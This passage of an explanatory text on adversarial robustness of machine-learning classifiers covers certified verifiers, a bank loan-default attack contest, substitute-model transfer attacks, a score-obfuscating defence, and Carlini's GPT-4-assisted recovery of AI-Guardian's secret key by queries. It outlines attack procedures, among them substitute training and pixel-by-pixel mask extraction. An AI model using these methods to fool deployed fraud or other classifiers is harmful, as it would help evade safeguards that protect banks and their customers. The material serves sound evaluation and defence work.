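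The calculated ranges are often far too wide. Suppose two units in a network both compute the same value $x$, which lies between −1 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but a verifier that treats the two ranges separately calculates a range of −2 to 2, because it ignores the fact that the two values are equal. In a deep network such errors build up, and the verifier may fail to certify an image that is safe.

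An exact verifier avoids this by considering every combination of states for the units that can be on or off. But 100 such units have about $10^{30}$ combinations, so exact methods need shortcuts and are practical mainly for small networks, such as the digit classifiers that Wong and colleagues checked. Randomised smoothing works with larger networks, but its guarantee is statistical and often covers only very small changes.

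A bound from a proof and a bound from an attack are most useful together. If $R_C$ is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and the verifier certifies, then

$$R_C \le R \le R_A, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R_A - R \le R_A - R_C.$$

Obscurity can have inflated the score by at most the gap between the model's accuracy under the best attack and the share of test images on which it is proven robust. If a proof covers 40% of the test images and the best attack leaves 65% accuracy, obscurity accounts for at most 25 points. If the two figures are equal, it accounts for none.

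A low certified figure may reflect an imprecise verifier rather than a weak model. Designers can train a network to be easier to verify, but Zimmermann and colleagues noted in 2022 that certified defences were still less robust than adversarially trained networks. A certificate also covers only the alterations in its definition, so a proof for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel does not cover a slightly rotated photograph.

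Finally, the software that produces the proof can contain errors. Talluri reports that SoundnessBench, a benchmark by He and colleagues, revealed bugs in three established verifiers. The benchmark includes networks with deliberately hidden adversarial examples, so a verifier must be wrong if it certifies a network as robust on an input that has one.

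## What secrecy adds when the model stays hidden

Most attackers never get access to the model they want to fool. A fraudster applying for a loan doesn't see the bank's model weights, and a spammer sees only whether her messages arrive. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) therefore call white-box assumptions frequently unrealistic for models that people use through a remote service.

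On this view, secrecy only has to make an attack cost more than it earns, even if it doesn't stop every attacker or last for ever. A contest with hidden models might then predict real losses better than a white-box test, which gives the attacker full access to the model that real attackers rarely have.

The strength of this case depends on how often an attacker can query the model. In tests by Javeri and colleagues, Square Attack fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network on 99.4% of images at a budget of 12.75/255. It needed 112 queries on average, and 134 for an ImageNet network. At ten queries a second, 112 queries would take about 11 seconds. At one a month, which might be all a loan applicant could make, they would take more than nine years. The attack also needs the model's probabilities, which a loan applicant does not see.

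### A contest on bank transactions

*Designing an attack-defense game* (Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in which attackers worked first with the model and then without it. The model used 300 of a bank customer's transactions to predict whether she would default on a loan, as about 4% of customers did. Attackers could change up to ten transactions per customer, and the amounts had to stay within the usual range for that type of purchase.

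The organisers measured the model's performance by its ROC AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen customer who repaid. Random guessing gives a score of 0.5.

In the first phase, attackers received the model itself, an undefended neural network. The 58 participants made 649 submissions, and the best attack lowered the ROC AUC from about 0.69 to about 0.25, which means that the network ranked a pair of customers from opposite classes in the wrong order about three times out of four. Zaytsev and colleagues estimate from the dates of the best submissions that attackers may need only about two weeks to compromise a leaked model completely.

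In the second phase, the ten best teams from the attack track and the ten best from the defence track each entered an attack and a defended model. The organisers ran every attack against every model, and no team saw a rival's model. The ROC AUC fell by only about 0.05 on average, and hardly at all in some pairings. Zaytsev and colleagues conclude that the most effective defence is to hide the model.

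However, the phases differed in more than secrecy. The hidden models also had defences, and most of them used boosted decision trees instead of a neural network. A later experiment by the same researchers helps separate these effects. The table gives the ROC AUC of six models under several attacks, which searched for the ten most harmful changes to each customer's transactions. The last column gives the results for the attack track winner's method, which guided the search with a collection of boosted models trained for the purpose.

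| Model under attack | No attack | Ten random changes | Search on the plain network | Search on the single boosted model | Winner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| The same network, averaged over nine random samples of transactions | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Single boosted model | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Two boosted models | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
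| Five boosted models | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Boosted models with a filter | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

An attack built on the plain network did little more damage to the boosted models than random changes did, and the reverse was also true. Much of the protection in the second phase therefore came from differences between types of model. An attacker who guesses the type correctly is hindered less by not having the weights. Against the single boosted model, the winner's attack did about two-fifths of the damage done by an attack built directly on that model. The type was not hard to guess, since most teams in the defence track used boosted trees.

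The table contains no attack built on the model in the last row, so its figures don't show whether that model would withstand an attacker who had its filter. The filter removes transactions that look like an attacker's changes, and its designers trained it on examples of several attacks, much as the NIPS 2017 winner trained its denoiser. The averaged network in the second row is open to a similar doubt, because the only attack built on it used gradients, and the table has no search aimed at the averaged scores.

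The contest also only partly resembled real fraud. Participants received labelled records of 7,080 customers of the same bank and could train their own models on them, but few fraudsters have such data. On the other hand, the 0.05 figure averages strong and weak attacks, while a real fraudster can focus on one bank and use whatever works best there.

The two-week estimate comes from a single contest with one undefended model, so it is a rough guide at most. According to Zaytsev and colleagues, defenders also needed about two weeks to improve the model substantially, and they were working against a weak attack that never changed. A bank that started on a defence only after a leak would probably finish too late.

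### How the secret leaks

An attacker can learn much of what she needs without stealing the weights. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues described the standard method in 2017:

1. She collects some inputs of the right kind and asks the target model to classify them.
2. She trains a substitute model on the answers.
3. She alters the inputs in directions that change the substitute's output quickly, asks the target about these too, and trains the substitute again.
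4. She builds adversarial examples on the substitute, for instance with FGSM, and sends them to the target.

The substitute only has to make mistakes similar to the target's near the inputs the attacker wants to alter. Zaytsev and colleagues found that the attack's success depends heavily on the choice of substitute. When the substitute resembled the target, ten changed transactions lowered the ROC AUC by up to 0.4, but when the architectures differed, the damage was close to that of random changes. An attacker who doesn't know the architecture can train several kinds of substitute and attack them together.

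Most of this work has to be done only once. Suppose an attacker spends $F$ queries on learning about the model and a further $q$ on each adversarial example. If she makes $N$ examples, the average cost of each is

$$\frac{F}{N} + q.$$

With a good substitute, $q$ can be as low as one, the query that delivers the attack. If the substitute took 10,000 queries to train, an attacker needs 10,001 queries to produce a single example, but an average of only 11 per example to produce a thousand. Limits on queries per customer therefore work best against people who attack once. Someone who attacks repeatedly can spread the queries over many accounts and share the substitute with others.

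The weights can also leak. Employees can copy them, intruders can steal them, and a company may publish an older version. If the model runs on customers' phones, an attacker can get a copy simply by being a customer. Even if obfuscating the program hid the weights from her, she could still query the model as many times as she liked.

### Misleading an attacker who sends queries

Some defences let attackers query the model but return misleading answers. Gradient Confusion Defense, proposed by Javeri and colleagues, leaves the classifier unchanged and alters only the probabilities it returns.

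The defence targets attacks that try to reduce the margin $m(x)$, the difference between the two highest probabilities. Suppose a small change to a picture of a dog lowers the real margin from 0.60 to 0.58. An attacker who sees these figures keeps the change. If the service instead reports that the margin rose from 0.60 to 0.61, she discards the change, although it would have helped her.

To produce such answers, the defence looks for altered probabilities $\tilde p$, with margin $\tilde m$, that make

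$$\langle \nabla_x m(x),\, \nabla_x \tilde m(x)\rangle$$

as small as possible. The product is negative when the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions. The most probable class has to stay the same, and the probabilities should change by no more than 0.5 in total. Solving this exactly is difficult, because the best answer depends on a gradient that depends on the answer. The defence therefore assumes that the altered outputs respond to each pixel in nearly the same way as the original ones do, and lets a numerical optimiser find the rest. This increases the time per classification by about 15%.

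Javeri and colleagues allowed each attack 1,000 queries per image. The results below are for a CIFAR-10 network, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets. The first three attacks could change each pixel value by up to 12.75/255, and the last two were limited in other ways.

| Attack | Success without the defence | Success with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, per-pixel limit | 99.4% (112) | 30.7% (11) |
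| SignAttack | 99.0% (230) | 14.5% (72) |
| Bandit attack, per-pixel limit | 98.0% (186) | 28.1% (99) |
| Square Attack, limit on the total change | 87.8% (466) | 4.2% (21) |
| BruSLeAttack, limit on the number of pixels | 79.8% (235) | 38.6% (270) |

The defence did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images. The average query counts leave out failed attacks, so the lower counts in most rows do not mean that attacks became more efficient. With the defence in place, Square Attack fooled the model on nearly a third of the images after about 11 queries each, then made hardly any progress. The model was probably so easy to fool on those images that the attacker did not need the probabilities.

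#### What the proofs leave open

The paper offers two theorems in support of the defence. One concerns attacks that try random changes and keep those that seem to help. If the changes are very small, the attacker makes the wrong decision in a share $\theta/180°$ of cases, where $\theta$ is the angle between the true gradient and the one she sees. The same geometry gives the progress she still makes, which is $\cos\theta$ times what it would be with honest answers:

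| Angle | Wrong decisions | Progress compared with honest answers |
|---|---|---|
| 27° | 15% | 89% |
| 50° | 28% | 64% |
| 84° | 47% | 10% |
| 90° | 50% | 0% |

Javeri and colleagues measured angles of 24.5° to 84.4° between the true and altered gradients on ten ImageNet photographs, with many near 50°. On CIFAR-10, the average stayed around 25° to 28°. At these angles the altered gradient still leads towards an error, and at 27° it is almost as useful as the true one. The angles alone therefore can't explain why Square Attack's success fell from 99.4% to 30.7%. The theorem guarantees little for the large steps that real attacks take, so some other effect of the altered probabilities may be stopping them.

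The other theorem concerns attacks that estimate the gradient. It gives an upper limit on the average size of the true gradient during the attack, and the defence can raise that limit. A higher limit weakens the attacker's guarantee but does not prove that the attack takes longer. The argument also requires the two gradients to be more than 90° apart, which the measured angles do not support. The claim that the defence "provably slows" these attacks is therefore too strong, and the evidence for a slowdown comes from the experiments.

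#### Attackers who know about the defence

Javeri and colleagues tested two adaptive versions of Square Attack on a transformer network for ImageNet. One averaged ten answers to each query and succeeded on 24.0% of images. The other, Pendulum, reversed direction when progress stalled and succeeded on 30.1%.

Neither attack suits this defence. The defence is deterministic, so sending the same query ten times wastes nine queries. The ordinary Square Attack with a per-pixel limit had already succeeded on 33.8% of images for the same network. If the adaptive tests used the same limit, as seems likely, both were weaker than the attack they were meant to improve on.

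The Pendulum attack worked better against AAA, an earlier defence that bends the reported scores into a regular wave. Under the per-pixel limit, it succeeded 40.5% of the time, compared with 26.7% for the ordinary attack. AAA thus lost some of its protection once attackers knew what kind of false answer to expect. An attack designed around gradient confusion might also weaken the newer defence.

An attacker can more simply ignore the probabilities. The defence never changes the predicted class, so it has no effect on an attack that uses only labels or on one transferred from a substitute model. The experiments tested neither attack. They also stopped at 1,000 queries, although Javeri and colleagues criticise random defences because attackers can overcome them with more queries.

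Gradient confusion leaves the decision boundary where it was, so it is deliberate gradient masking against black-box attackers. At most, it forces them to use labels or substitute models. A service could achieve at least as much by returning only the label, which gives an attacker less information. The defence therefore makes sense only where customers need the probabilities, and it distorts those considerably. On ImageNet the total change averaged 0.58, equivalent to moving 29 percentage points of probability from some classes to others. That exceeds the intended limit of 0.5, probably because the defence rescales the probabilities after the optimiser has finished.

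### Secret mechanisms and secret keys

A designer can keep the mechanism of a defence secret, or publish the mechanism and keep only a key secret. Kerckhoffs's principle permits the second approach, provided the key is short, easy to replace and impossible to infer from the model's outputs.

AI-Guardian, a defence presented at the 2023 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, tried to use a key. Its designers let attackers have the network $f$ and kept three things on the server: a mask $M$ that marks some pixels with 0 and the rest with 1, a pattern $Z$, and a permutation $P$ that shuffles the class labels. Before classifying an image $x$, the server overwrites the marked pixels with the pattern:

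$$t(x) = M\cdot x + (1-M)\cdot Z.$$

During training, $f$ learns to give an ordinary image its correct label $y$ and the overwritten image the shuffled label $P(y)$. The server undoes the shuffling, so its final answer is $P^{-1}(f(t(x)))$. An adversarial example built on $f$ alone usually fails, because $f$ behaves differently when the pattern is present. The designers argued that attackers would have to hack the server to get the secret.

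Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, recovered all of it through ordinary queries. He directed the attack, and the language model GPT-4 wrote the code. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, which have 28 × 28 pixels, the attack has three stages:

1. To find the mask, the attacker sends a black image, then one image for each pixel with only that pixel lit. If the logits are exactly the same as for the black image, the server has overwritten the pixel. This takes 785 queries.
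2. To find the permutation, she looks for a small alteration that turns many images of one class into another, and tries every pair of classes. Training has made $f$ ready to switch from $y$ to $P(y)$, so that switch is the easiest. She needs only $f$ for this and sends no queries.
3. To find the pattern, she adjusts a guess until her own copy of the defence gives the same logits as the server. Each answer contains ten numbers, so 78 queries are enough to determine up to 784 pixel values, and she can reuse the answers from the first stage.

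To test each stage of the attack, Carlini trained 100 models with different secrets, and he recovered every secret perfectly. With the key, an attacker can run PGD on the complete defence. Against the designers' own models, at a budget of 0.25, the attack produced the class Carlini chose for 92% of images. He describes this as robustness falling from a claimed 98% to 8%. The 8% seem to be images that were misclassified, but not as the chosen class, since he also reports 0% accuracy. The designers acknowledged that the attack works against their defence.

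The key was large enough, with $2^{784}$ possible masks, far more than the number of keys for any common cipher. But the attacker could test each pixel separately. A good cipher prevents this because a key with one wrong bit produces output as useless as that from any other wrong key.

The key was also hard to replace. The network learns to react to one mask and pattern, so a new key requires retraining. The designers did not define how to generate a new key, beyond advising users to try different patterns.

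A service could make the recovery harder by withholding the logits and returning only a label. Carlini's first stage would then fail as described, because changing a single pixel usually does not change the label. But an attacker could start from an image at the decision boundary, where a tiny change is enough to change the label, and make each pixel lighter and then darker. Pixels that the server overwrites would never change the label. At two queries per pixel, this takes about 1,600 queries, or more if some of the other pixels also have no effect on that image. Carlini did not test this method. He also developed an attack that needs no queries to the defended model, so withholding the logits could not have stopped it. He reports that it worked well, though less well than the one he published.

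The number of queries he needed also fell quickly as he worked. His first successful method for recovering the pattern took hundreds of thousands, and his final one took none beyond those he had already sent for the mask. A designer who uses the first working attack to estimate how long a secret will last may therefore overestimate it several hundredfold.

The original results contained warning signs. The designers reported that attackers who could replace the central 90% of an image succeeded less than 15% of the time. One standard attack on MNIST succeeded 20% of the time at a budget of 0.75, but less than 10% at 1.0. Both results suggest that the attacks were not working properly. The evaluation also included no attempt to extract the key, although the defence depended on it.

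### How to word a black-box claim

A claim about black-box attackers is fair if the owner really controls access to the model and the test gives attackers everything else they could plausibly get. They should know the defence's mechanism, and be free to use labels, substitutes and any combination of the two. If there is a key, they should try to recover it. The report of the test should state:

- what the attackers knew about the architecture and training data
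- whether they saw probabilities or only labels
- how many queries they could send, both per input and in total
- which attacks they tried, and the result of the best one
- the accuracy that remains when an attacker has the weights

Without the last figure, "robust to black-box attacks" could describe either a model that resists every attacker or one that anyone with the model file can attack successfully.

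A fair claim for gradient confusion would be that score-based attacks with at most 1,000 queries per image succeeded on between 1% and 39% of CIFAR-10 images, and that the tests included no label-only or transfer attacks. A fair claim for the bank contest would be that attacks prepared without the defended models lowered ROC AUC by about 0.05 on average, and that the contest did not test those models against attackers who had them. AI-Guardian's 98% applied only to attackers who did not try to find the key, and its designers had no basis for a claim about other attackers.
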